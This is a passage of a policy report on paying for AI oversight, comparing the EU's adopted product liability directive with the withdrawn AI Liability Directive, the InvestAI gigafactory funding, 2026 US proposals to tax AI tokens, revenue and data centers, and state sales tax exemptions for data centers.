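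The company can rebut these presumptions. It can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale, because it supplied the update. However, it isn't liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect. This defense could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often don't know why a model behaves as it does. Countries may remove the defense for particular types of product.

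Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. It also excludes discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have filled some of these gaps. It would have applied to claims that someone was at fault, and left each country to define fault and decide which kinds of harm deserve compensation. The Commission gave AI recruitment services as one example in its explanation, which EUbusiness published.

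Suppose a hiring tool gives a woman a low score because its training data came mostly from men, and the employer's system automatically rejects her. She could ask the developer for its records. If the developer refused and the tool counted as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, she could ask a court to order disclosure even before suing. If the developer defied such an order during the lawsuit, the court would presume that it had broken the duty in question.

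If the records showed that the training data broke the AI Act's quality rules, the court could presume that the bad data had influenced her score. She would still have to prove that the score cost her the job. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the preamble excluded damage "caused by a human assessment," so the proposal might not have helped her if a recruiter had read the score and then made the decision.

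The AI proposal created no new grounds for suing, but it would still have cost developers money. Suppose the woman's claim is worth €20,000 and a lawsuit would cost her €8,000 whether she wins or loses. With a 30% chance of winning, her expected award is €6,000, so she won't sue. If disclosure and the presumptions raise her chance to 50%, her expected award is €10,000 and she probably will.

| | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
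|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Individuals | Individuals, companies and public bodies |
| Whom they could sue | Manufacturers and importers, and sometimes sellers | Anyone at fault, including businesses that use AI |
| Harm | Death, injury, and damage to property or personal data | Whatever national law compensates |
| Does fault matter? | No | Yes |
| What a court could presume | A defect, or its link to the damage | Breach of a duty, or its link to the AI system's output |
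| Could countries adopt stronger rules? | Generally no | Yes |
| Outcome | Adopted in 2024 | Withdrawn in 2025 |

EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for countries to pass their national versions of the product law. By June 2026, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by December 4, although its government said it would meet the deadline. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the existing national law.

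The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline. However, an old product counts as new once it is substantially modified, and the directive mentions software updates and continuous learning as examples of such modifications. AI developers update their models so often that many existing products may soon fall under the new rules.

### How the milder proposal failed

The stricter of the two proposals passed. If lawmakers mainly responded to how much a rule would cost AI developers, the less strict one would probably have passed instead.

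The Commission had tried to keep the AI proposal mild. Its public consultation in 2021 and 2022 drew 233 responses. Consumer groups, academics and members of the public strongly supported strict liability for AI together with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded thought strict liability disproportionate, but more were willing to accept easier rules of proof, especially among the smaller ones. The Commission chose the easier rules of proof and left strict liability to a later review. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of weakening, but the weakened bill still failed.

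Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes "a general lack of interest" among national governments, whose diplomats questioned the need for a separate AI law while they were already extending product liability to software. On February 11, 2025, the Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its annual work program. Its reason, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, was "no foreseeable agreement."

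Axel Voss, the center-right German who led Parliament's work on the bill, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025) and accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech" (Wiggin). Civil society groups protested the withdrawal in an open letter, while industry groups called it a "positive and welcome development" (HR Policy Global, *EU*).

Some members of Parliament's consumer protection committee thought the bill "unnecessary and premature," but the committee's coordinators voted to keep working on it, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*. The Commission formally withdrew the bill in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

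American pressure may have contributed to the withdrawal of the AI liability directive. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, noted that the announcement followed Vice President JD Vance's criticism of regulation at an AI summit in Paris. But the bill was already in trouble before the summit, and the Commission dropped 37 proposals in the same work program, according to Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025). A general campaign to cut regulation could have ended the bill without any special effort by AI companies or the United States.

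### Cost, timing and overlap

The product law applies to makers of toys, cars and kettles as well as AI. The usual explanation would therefore be that its costs were spread too widely to provoke much lobbying, while the AI proposal's costs fell on a few developers.

Manufacturers of physical goods were already strictly liable under a 1985 directive. Much of the new liability under the product law falls on software companies, because it had been unclear whether the old directive covered them, so the law's new costs were also fairly concentrated. The AI proposal covered any business that used AI, so its costs were more diffuse than its name suggests. The usual explanation may still be partly right, but the two bills differ less in how concentrated their costs were than they first appear to.

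The two proposals differ more in what they offered business in return. The product law stops countries from adopting stricter rules, much as preemption would stop American states. The AI proposal would have let countries adopt rules more favorable to claimants. Because it changed only the rules of proof, companies would also still have needed advice on 27 national systems. Verfassungsblog concludes that its withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses. Jones Day finds that national drafts of the product law already diverge, so that law's uniformity is limited too.

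The AI proposal also fell behind the product proposal, although both started at the same time. It took its definitions from the AI Act, and for high-risk systems it defined a developer's fault as breaching certain duties in that act. The AI Act was not final until June 2024, and by then the product law was nearly finished. Governments' ambassadors had approved a compromise text of the product law on January 24, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), and Parliament had voted for it in March.

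The Commission still wanted the second law that summer and issued an updated version, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), to fit the finished AI Act. But voters had just elected a new Parliament, and Kroet reports that Voss began work on the rules only in February 2025, the month the Commission announced their withdrawal. Parliament had therefore hardly begun to find out whether agreement was possible. However, governments could have negotiated the bill alongside the AI Act if they had badly wanted it, so their indifference partly caused the delay.

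Overlap is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because people gave it as a reason at the time. Besides the diplomats, the law firm Reed Smith argued in *The EU legislative machine pulls back* that ordinary civil law and the new product law "should suffice." Even Voss worried about overlap in July 2024, though he thought the product law left enough "loopholes" to justify continuing with the second bill. The product law does not cover the woman rejected by the hiring tool, for example. But it already covered the people whose claims are easiest to explain to voters, such as a child injured in a fire, which probably reduced support for the second bill.

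Delay and overlap also reinforced each other. While both bills were pending, the Commission could present them as two halves of a package. Once the product law had passed, the case for the AI bill rested on the remaining gaps, and the Commission was looking for bills to drop. This explains the outcome better than industry lobbying does, since software companies had more reason to fight the product law, which imposed strict liability, and didn't stop it.

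The product law also had the advantage of updating an existing law. The EU had harmonized product liability since 1985, whereas the AI proposal would have changed national rules on fault. In the AI proposal, the Commission itself admitted that governments were reluctant to reform this area together. Britain may also extend existing law rather than write a separate one for AI. On October 8, 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products under strict liability, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

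### InvestAI and the gigafactories

On the day the Commission adopted its list of withdrawals, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. The plan subsidizes building AI rather than making it safer. About €150 billion was to come from companies and investors. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories," very large computing sites for training and running AI models.

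The gigafactory plan had grown by July 30, 2026, when EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, opened bidding for up to seven sites at a total cost of about €30 billion. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, just over €10 billion of this would be public money, including money from national governments, with another €20 billion hoped for from private investors. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed.

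The terms of the tender appear to explain the gap. InfoCom's *Γιατί η Ελλάδα βάζει 350 εκατ. ευρώ στην κούρσα των AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU will pay up to €100 million for the first phase of each of four smaller sites and up to €200 million for each of three larger ones, or €1 billion in total. Expanding the sites would add up to €400 million for each smaller one and €800 million for each larger one, or another €4 billion. National governments must at least match the EU's money, which brings the public total to €10 billion.

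| Money | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI as a whole | €200 billion | Target, mostly private money |
| Private investment in gigafactories | €20 billion or more | Hoped for |
| EU money for the first phase | About €1 billion | Committed; winners not yet chosen |
| EU money for expansion | Up to €4 billion | Planned |
| National governments' share | About €5 billion | About €3 billion pledged |

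The national pledges came from 18 of the 27 governments, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which cites Politico. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each pledged €100 million. Greece has already transferred €350 million to EuroHPC, though the money may go to other computing projects if no Greek site wins.

Nine governments pledged nothing. The Dutch government wrote in March that its current budget had no room for the commitment. The €10 billion comes to about €22 each for roughly 450 million people, and taxpayers did not organize against it. But a finance ministry has to find the money within a limited budget, so it may resist on taxpayers' behalf even when they don't. CAISI's $10 million was too small to provoke much resistance. The Dutch refusal supports the idea that large subsidies meet opposition that small ones don't.

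The plan also shows how a subsidy gains supporters. The EU raised the number of sites to seven after strong interest in an earlier round, and Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reports that the sites must be spread over at least seven countries. That gives more governments and local companies a reason to back the program. In Spain, for example, the telephone company Telefónica and the bank Santander partnered to bid. CAISI has no such group of potential recipients.

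InvestAI and the AI Liability Directive needed different levels of political support, so the events of February 2025 were not a direct contest between a subsidy and a liability rule. Announcing InvestAI took only a speech, while the directive needed a majority in Parliament and broad agreement among governments. The directive would also have bound all 27 member states, whereas a government that disliked the gigafactories could decline to fund them. By early December 2026, the EU had a strict liability law that covered AI but had not yet chosen any gigafactories to fund.

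Bids were due on November 12, 2026, and EuroHPC planned to choose the winners by early 2027. Most of the public money is supposed to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. All the national governments must approve that budget, including the nine that pledged nothing for the sites.

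## US proposals to tax tokens, AI revenue and data centers

In 2026, members of Congress made at least ten proposals to tax AI companies and data centers or end their tax breaks. None had become law by late November. Some would raise billions of dollars a year, far more than New York's charge on frontier developers is likely to. The sponsors mostly wanted to spend the money on workers and households rather than on making AI safer.

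### Four things to tax

To tax AI, a legislature has to choose something it can measure. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including water fees and a tax on robotaxis, but most of the debate concerns four tax bases.

| Tax base | Who sends the payment | How to measure it | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers, or the owners of their chips | Hours of chip time, or number of operations | Train abroad, or train more efficiently |
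| Tokens | Companies that sell access to models | Billing records | Change what counts as a token, or run an untaxed model |
| AI revenue | Companies that sell AI products | Company accounts | Bundle AI with other products |
| Data center receipts or electricity | Data center operators | Accounts or electricity meters | Build abroad; for receipts, use the computing in-house |

None of the ten proposals taxes training compute directly. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, for a total of $100 million. A 10% compute levy would cost it $10 million. If the developer learns to train an equally capable model with half the chip time, it owes half as much, although the model is just as dangerous. A developer could also avoid the levy by training the model in another country and transferring the file to the US.

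Tokens are easier to count because companies already bill their largest customers by the token, as Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out in The American Prospect. But each developer decides how its models divide text into tokens. If a developer made each token hold 25% more text, the same conversation would use 20% fewer tokens, and a per-token charge would raise 20% less from it.

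A tax on AI revenue avoids the need to define a token, but someone has to decide which revenue comes from AI. If a company sells office software with a built-in chatbot for $30 a month, it will want to attribute as little of the $30 as possible to the chatbot.

Data centers are hard to hide, and meters measure their electricity use about as reliably as tax officials could hope for. But meter readings don't show whether a data center is training AI models or storing photos.

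### The proposals and their sponsors

Seven of the ten lead sponsors are Democrats, two are Republicans, and one, Bernie Sanders of Vermont, is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

| Lead sponsor | Main provision | Stage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Casar (D) | Tax on AI revenue or token value, rising with unemployment | Bill in House committees |
| Sanders (I) | Tax paid in shares, equal to half the company | Bill in Senate Finance Committee |
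| Warren (D) | Tax on data centers' energy use | Newspaper and magazine advocacy |
| Salinas (D) | Tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers | House bill |
| Gallego (D) | 10% tax on data center receipts | White paper |
| Wyden (D) | Tax on data center receipts; loss of four tax breaks | Discussion draft |
| Moreno (R) | Tax equal to a data center's state and local incentives | Senate bill |
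| Warner (D) | No immediate write-offs for AI data centers | Senate bill |
| McDonald Rivet (D) | No immediate write-offs or Opportunity Zone benefits | House bill |
| Hawley (R) | No Opportunity Zone benefits | Senate bill |

### Why a flat token tax hits cheap models hardest

The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal token tax in May 2026, Digital Today reported. Commercial AI providers would pay less than 50 cents per million tokens. Cuban thought the tax could raise about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million, that would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

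Developers charge separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and those the model produces (output). If a model sells for $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens equals 12.5% of the input price and 2.5% of the output price. For a cheaper model priced at 20 cents and 80 cents, the same tax equals 250% and 62.5%.

Suppose a customer sends a 10,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary. With the expensive model, this costs 6 cents and the tax adds about half a cent, or 9%. With the cheap model, it costs about a quarter of a cent, so the same tax almost triples the price.

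Sellers of cheap models would therefore have the strongest reason to fight Cuban's tax, along with companies that offer free chatbots and earn nothing on most tokens. Businesses that use AI to search long documents would probably oppose it too, because they buy so many input tokens. A developer with an expensive model might gain customers from cheaper rivals, although it would still prefer no tax.

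Cuban would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. Customers could easily avoid the tax by switching to these models, so taxed sellers would find it hard to pass the cost on. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, objected that the tax would make foreign models more attractive and require the government to track everyone's AI use.

Casar's bill mostly avoids the problem with cheap models by charging a percentage. He introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on August 6 with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports starting rates of 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever produces more tax.

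The revenue tax will usually be the larger one. If tokens are valued at market prices, the token tax applies only when a company's revenue is less than two-thirds of what its tokens are worth. For example, a company that supplied tokens worth $1 billion but earned only $600 million would pay the $20 million token tax rather than the $18 million revenue tax. In an interview reproduced by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that using two bases would stop companies from gaming the definition of a token.

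Open-weight models are harder to tax because the developer may sell nothing. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a company would pay the tax if it used such a model to cut workforce costs. Tax officials would have to find out why a company employs fewer people, which is much harder than checking an invoice.

The rates start low and rise if unemployment exceeds 5%. Casar argues that this would make the jobs program grow when people need it. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis, and AI companies would still face a higher tax.

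### What 3% of revenue would raise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who said Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion. On those figures, the two companies would pay about $4 billion a year.

This estimate is rough because the revenue figures are unaudited. Companies typically calculate annualized revenue by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12, which can overstate or understate actual annual revenue. The tax might not cover the revenue that comes from foreign customers, but Google and other developers would also pay it.

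Even half of $4 billion would be 200 times CAISI's appropriation. A tax of less than 0.1% on the two companies' reported revenue would fund a $100 million safety program.

### Sanders's tax in shares

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, has been in the Senate Finance Committee since June 18, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require a covered company to issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. It would pay no cash, but its existing shareholders would own half of the company instead of all of it.

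The bill would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. This is broader than Osmonbekov's description of a one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and would presumably include Nvidia. The tax is also not quite one-time, because a company that later issued shares to pay its staff or raise money would have to give the government an equal number.

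Congress could then spend 5% of the fund's value each year on payments to Americans or on needs such as health care and housing. The government's half of a company worth $1 trillion would allow $25 billion of spending a year. But it is unclear where the cash would come from, because the bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares and unprofitable companies seldom pay dividends.

This bill could affect AI safety more than the others. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose company directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. That power might do more good than a large research grant if the commission used it well, but poor use would leave the government with half the votes at several competing AI companies and little benefit.

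Existing shareholders would lose about half of what they own, so Olson's theory predicts that they would spend heavily to stop the bill.

### Taxing data centers' receipts or electricity

The proposal with the most powerful sponsor comes from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which the committee's Democratic staff published in August 2026, recommends an excise tax on data centers' gross receipts (revenue before costs). The rate would be in the "low single-digit" range.

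The company that operates the data center would pay, regardless of who owns the building. Wyden's staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate computer rooms and small local operators. For all but the largest companies, they would also exempt the share of a data center's equipment that dates from before 2024.

The main way to avoid a receipts tax is to have no receipts, as would happen if Google ran its own chatbot in its own data center and no customer paid for the computing as such. The staff proposes estimating what the computing would have sold for. Officials would add a share of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's running costs, then add a profit margin. If the costs came to $800 million and the margin was 25%, the company would owe tax on at least $1 billion. This rule would apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to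 data centers that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

Wyden released draft legislation in the fall with Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. The draft does not yet specify the tax rate, but it would be higher for data centers that serve hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, according to *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) by Mayer Brown, a law firm with corporate clients.

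The draft bill treats real estate investment trusts (REITs) more mildly than the white paper did. REITs are companies that own property and largely avoid corporate income tax by paying their profits out to shareholders. The white paper would have denied this tax treatment to rent from all new data centers. The draft denies it only to privately held REITs that buy large data centers, according to Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*. Property companies have an experienced lobby, whose newsletter had described the white paper as a set of "tax penalties" (Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026)). Peltzman's model predicts this kind of partial exemption, though there is no direct evidence that lobbying caused the change.

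Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, would tax data center receipts at 10%. Warren had earlier proposed a tax on energy use. She wrote in *Time* that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay," according to Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a similar tax in a House bill, which would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Virginia has enacted the country's first tax on data centers' electricity, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

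A data center that used 100 megawatts all year and took in $1 billion would pay about $8.8 million under Salinas's bill, $20 million under Wyden's tax if the rate were 2%, and $100 million under Gallego's proposal. If its costs were $900 million, Gallego's tax would take its whole profit unless the data center could raise its prices.

### Taking away existing tax breaks

Several senators would remove tax breaks that the AI industry already uses rather than tax its revenue. The most valuable is probably bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable income in the year it starts using the equipment, instead of spreading the deduction over several years.

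A company that buys $1 billion of servers and pays the 21% corporate tax rate saves $210 million in the first year if it can deduct the full cost immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year. The total saving is the same, but the government would collect $168 million more in the first year and that much less over the next four.

The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), which Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 21, would deny AI data centers the immediate deduction unless their buildings have a high environmental rating. It would also require operators to report their electricity and water use.

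*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson for the center-right Tax Foundation, estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 through 2036. About $26 billion would arrive in the first four years, and the bill would be losing money by 2034. The estimates range from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion, depending mainly on how many data centers the bill covers. Allowing for slower economic growth lowers the central estimate to $18.2 billion.

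Two other bills would deny data centers Opportunity Zone tax breaks, which encourage investment in poorer areas. Josh Hawley sponsored one. Kristen McDonald Rivet, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored the other, which has 32 Democratic cosponsors and would also end bonus depreciation for data centers above 50 megawatts.

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has proposed the RECLAIM Act, which would tax a large AI data center at 100% of any incentives it received from state and local governments. If a county gave up $50 million in property tax to attract a data center, the data center would owe the federal government $50 million. The incentive would be worthless to the company, so the county would probably stop offering it, and the tax would then raise almost nothing.

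Law firms disagree about whether Moreno's bill would end bonus depreciation, a federal tax break, for data centers. Mayer Brown lists it among the bills that would, but Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) describes that part as a "sense of Congress," a nonbinding statement of opinion.

### Who would get the money

Casar would put the revenue into a Work Protection Administration, modeled on the New Deal's public jobs program. It would pay for work such as building housing and caring for children and the elderly. Salinas expects revenue of $1.76 billion a year and suggests uses such as protecting public lands and cleaning up hazardous waste, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Wyden's staff asked the public for suggestions and said he wanted to prioritize people harmed by AI's effects on the economy.

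Neither Sanders nor any of these three sponsors has reserved money for testing AI models or researching how they fail. Casar's bill could conceivably fund a little safety research, because his jobs program includes scientific research.

This is a missed opportunity if safety needs more money, but it makes political sense, because a levy gains organized supporters only if its sponsor promises the money to people who are already organized. Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, support Casar's bill, and some of their members might do the work it would fund. There are far fewer AI safety researchers, so they cannot offer comparable votes.

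In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue for spending AI tax revenue on oversight. They say that governments struggle to hire AI experts and pay for audits, and that a tax on the industry would provide a steady source of money. New York's charge funds oversight in this way on a small scale.

### Developers who say they would pay

Amodei said a 3% tax was not in his economic interest but was a "reasonable solution to the problem" of AI-driven unemployment. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that he also warned other billionaires in January that if they didn't support a good tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed the idea of taxes linked to automated labor. He met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, though the reports don't say he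 agreed to a half stake.

AI developers have selfish reasons to take this position. A tax on every developer puts none of them at a disadvantage, and each can pass some of the cost to customers. A developer that expects to be taxed eventually also has reason to help design the tax. Its form matters a great deal to Anthropic and OpenAI because, according to Ramzanali, neither is profitable and so neither pays federal corporate income tax. A tax on revenue would cost them money immediately, while a higher corporate rate would cost them nothing for now.

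Based on the reported figures, the 3% tax Amodei suggested would cost Anthropic about $2 billion a year. That makes his suggestion more impressive than a general call for higher taxes, but he made it when Congress was nowhere near accepting it.

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer when *Fortune* asked in September whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership, though both had openly supported a specific Illinois bill that would make them pay for audits. Their silence doesn't mean they oppose the proposals. The tax bills had little chance of passing in 2026, so the companies had little reason to lobby either way.

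Companies that own data centers have been less accommodating. When Virginia's senate voted to end a sales tax exemption, a trade group for large technology companies warned that this would "effectively halt investment," according to AP (2026). The industry therefore fights taxes that a legislature might pass, even though executives sound more willing to pay hypothetical ones. Hearings on Wyden's draft in 2027 would be a much better test of whether Anthropic and OpenAI mean what their chief executives have said.

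### The economists' dispute

The best-known theoretical objection is to taxing what businesses use to make other things. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) relies on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that under certain conditions a government should tax final sales rather than these inputs.

Suppose a drug company can analyze some data with $100 of computing or $105 of human labor. Without a tax, it would choose the computing. A 10% tax raises the price of computing to $110, so the company hires people instead. This wastes $5, and the tax raises no revenue.

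Albrecht also argues that companies would move their computing to other countries, and that a government would need very high rates to raise much money from such a narrow base. He thinks computing might deserve a subsidy, because cheaper chips and better models benefit people who didn't pay to develop them. But he is skeptical of arguments based on such side benefits, including his own.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who wrote a widely cited paper on taxation and AI, agree with much of this. Albrecht quotes their comparison of a compute levy to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." Korinek and Lockwood are more sympathetic to a tax on AI services that exempts business customers. The exemption removes the main objection, because the drug company would pay no tax and choose the cheaper method. Albrecht replies that this is just a sales tax, which is true but a weak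 argument against it.

Lockwood is also open to a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. He thinks taxes on consumption could raise a lot of money if AI caused earnings to collapse while consumers kept spending. That supports taxing consumption in general, but doesn't show that a token tax would raise much.

Supporters of Casar's bill reply that companies pay payroll taxes on workers but not on software, so the tax system already encourages them to automate, and a tax on AI could partly offset that distortion. Albrecht accepts that the distortion exists but would rather fix it directly. An ideal Congress would probably do that, but cutting payroll taxes would cost the government a great deal of money, while a tax on AI would raise some.

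In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center argue that supporters' two goals for AI taxes, slowing AI down and raising money, conflict. A tax high enough to stop people from using AI leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably won't slow AI much. They would tax capital income more heavily instead, since AI's profits are likely to go to shareholders. They also cite estimates that even rapid growth from AI would leave federal debt near 126% of annual economic output in 2056, up from 101% today, a gap too large for an AI tax to close.

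Faivre and Cen answer that different taxes can serve different purposes. If a data center raises its neighbors' electricity bills, a tax on its electricity use makes the operator pay for some of the harm and encourages it to use less. Utilities already measure electricity use, and the government can give the tax revenue to the neighbors. Faivre and Cen accept that taxes are a poor remedy for some harms, such as discrimination.

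These taxes are also poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk. A developer that tests its model carefully would pay the same tax on its chips, tokens or electricity as one that doesn't test at all. The taxes could still slow all developers down or fund oversight, but they wouldn't reward care as liability can.

Lautz and colleagues think AI needs no special tax because existing taxes on profits, property and capital gains will capture much of the money it makes. Ramzanali, who publicly endorsed Casar's approach, counters that five technology giants received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of those breaks only postpone tax, which supports Lautz and colleagues, but a company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing it.

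Lautz and colleagues also warn that a tax on gross receipts can take a large share of profits. A 4% tax takes 40% of the profit of a company that earns 10 cents per dollar of sales, and twice the profit of one that earns 2 cents. This is a good objection to Gallego's 10% rate. Their other warning, that companies will invest abroad, is harder to reconcile with their estimate that Warner's bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run.

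These objections are mostly about taxes large enough to slow AI, support displaced workers or reduce the national debt. They are much weaker against a levy that pays for safety research. The economic waste caused by a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 0.1% tax on AI revenue would cause about 1/900 as much waste as a 3% tax. Economists might still object to the administrative burden.

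### Prospects in 2027

All the bills expire on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Wyden is then due to become chairman of the Finance Committee, which writes the Senate's tax bills. He will be able to hold hearings and set its agenda. Democrats could pass a tax through budget reconciliation without Republican votes, but President Trump could veto it.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Many of their new members campaigned against data centers, but Ted Lieu of California, who may lead a proposed House committee on AI, says the country must keep building them to compete with China. A token tax and a data center tax would also fall on different companies, so Democrats will have to decide which part of the industry to tax.

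The law firm Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a standalone data center tax but could attach one to a bill the president wants or needs. Congress has to find more than $100 billion for highways and other infrastructure, and it will have to raise the federal debt limit in the second half of 2027. Trump's tax breaks for tips and overtime expire at the end of 2028, and he will want to extend them. These are real opportunities for a bargain, although law firms have an interest in persuading clients that new taxes are coming.

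Akin expects removing tax breaks to be easier than creating a new excise tax, because some Republicans already support it. Concentrated costs, the usual explanation for opposition, don't account for this difference, since ending bonus depreciation would hit much the same companies as a receipts tax and give them the same reason to fight it. The difference seems to be that Republicans can describe ending the tax break as removing special treatment for big technology companies, while a receipts tax is plainly a new tax. Size may also matter, as Warner's bill would raise at most about $7 billion in a single year in the central estimate, whereas Wyden's staff put hyperscalers' spending on data centers at roughly $700 billion for 2026.

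Moreno's bill doesn't fit that distinction neatly because it is clearly a new tax. Hawley told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad." Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who helps lead the Senate's AI caucus, thinks such taxes would slow American developers and send their work elsewhere. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators, or 12 if Democrats lose the Alaska race, which was still undecided in late November. By then, only Moreno and Hawley had put their names to any of these proposals, and Hawley's bill would end a single tax break.

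## State tax exemptions for data centers

Most states let data centers buy servers without paying sales tax. For more than a decade, this was one of the safest subsidies in American politics. The usual explanation is that a few large companies gain a great deal from it, while the state's other taxpayers share the cost. In 2026, though, Ohio stopped offering the exemption to new projects, and Virginia put a tax on data centers' electricity that should raise about $600 million a year.

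### Why states gave up the tax

Ohio's state sales tax is 5.75%, so a company that buys $1 billion of servers would normally owe $57.5 million. The exemption removes that tax and also covers cooling systems and construction materials. Operators might replace their server racks every couple of years, according to CBS News' *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*, and the exemption applies each time.

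The exemption costs the state more as companies spend more. Companies that received Ohio's exemption reported $27.2 billion of capital investment in 2025, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. A 5.75% sales tax on that amount would have been $1.56 billion, almost exactly what Ohio's tax department says the state gave up.

States offered the exemption because they were competing with each other. Suppose two neighboring states both charge sales tax on data centers and attract equal numbers of them. If one drops the tax, companies start to build there, so the other drops it too. Companies then build equally in both again, but neither state collects the tax, and neither can bring it back alone without losing projects to the other. By 2026, 38 states had some form of sales tax break for data centers.

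Data centers were getting special treatment from the exemption, since many other businesses pay sales tax on their computers. But an economist might deny that the exemption is a subsidy. Albrecht's argument against compute levies, that governments should tax final sales and not business inputs, also applies to sales tax on servers.

### A cost that needed no vote

CAISI has to ask Congress for its $10 million every year, but a tax exemption stays in the law until someone repeals it or it expires, and its cost can grow without any legislator voting for the increase. Because the state forgoes revenue rather than paying Amazon or Google directly, people learn the amount only if officials estimate and publish it.

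Good Jobs First, a research group that criticizes corporate subsidies, found in November 2025 that 36 states exempted data centers' building materials and equipment from taxes but only five disclosed the total cost, according to an article from The Register reposted by SoylentNews (2026). Indiana disclosed its figure only after the group criticized the state. The exemption was costing Indiana $655 million a year, of which $561 million went to Amazon.

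Published forecasts could be badly wrong. Most of the figures below for Virginia, Georgia and Texas come from TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*.

| State | Earlier forecast | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $136 million for fiscal 2025 | $1.57 billion in 2025, plus $446 million in local sales tax |
| Virginia | $57 million, made in 2021 | $1.6 billion to almost $2 billion a year |
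| Georgia | Just under $500 million for 2025 | Almost $2 billion |
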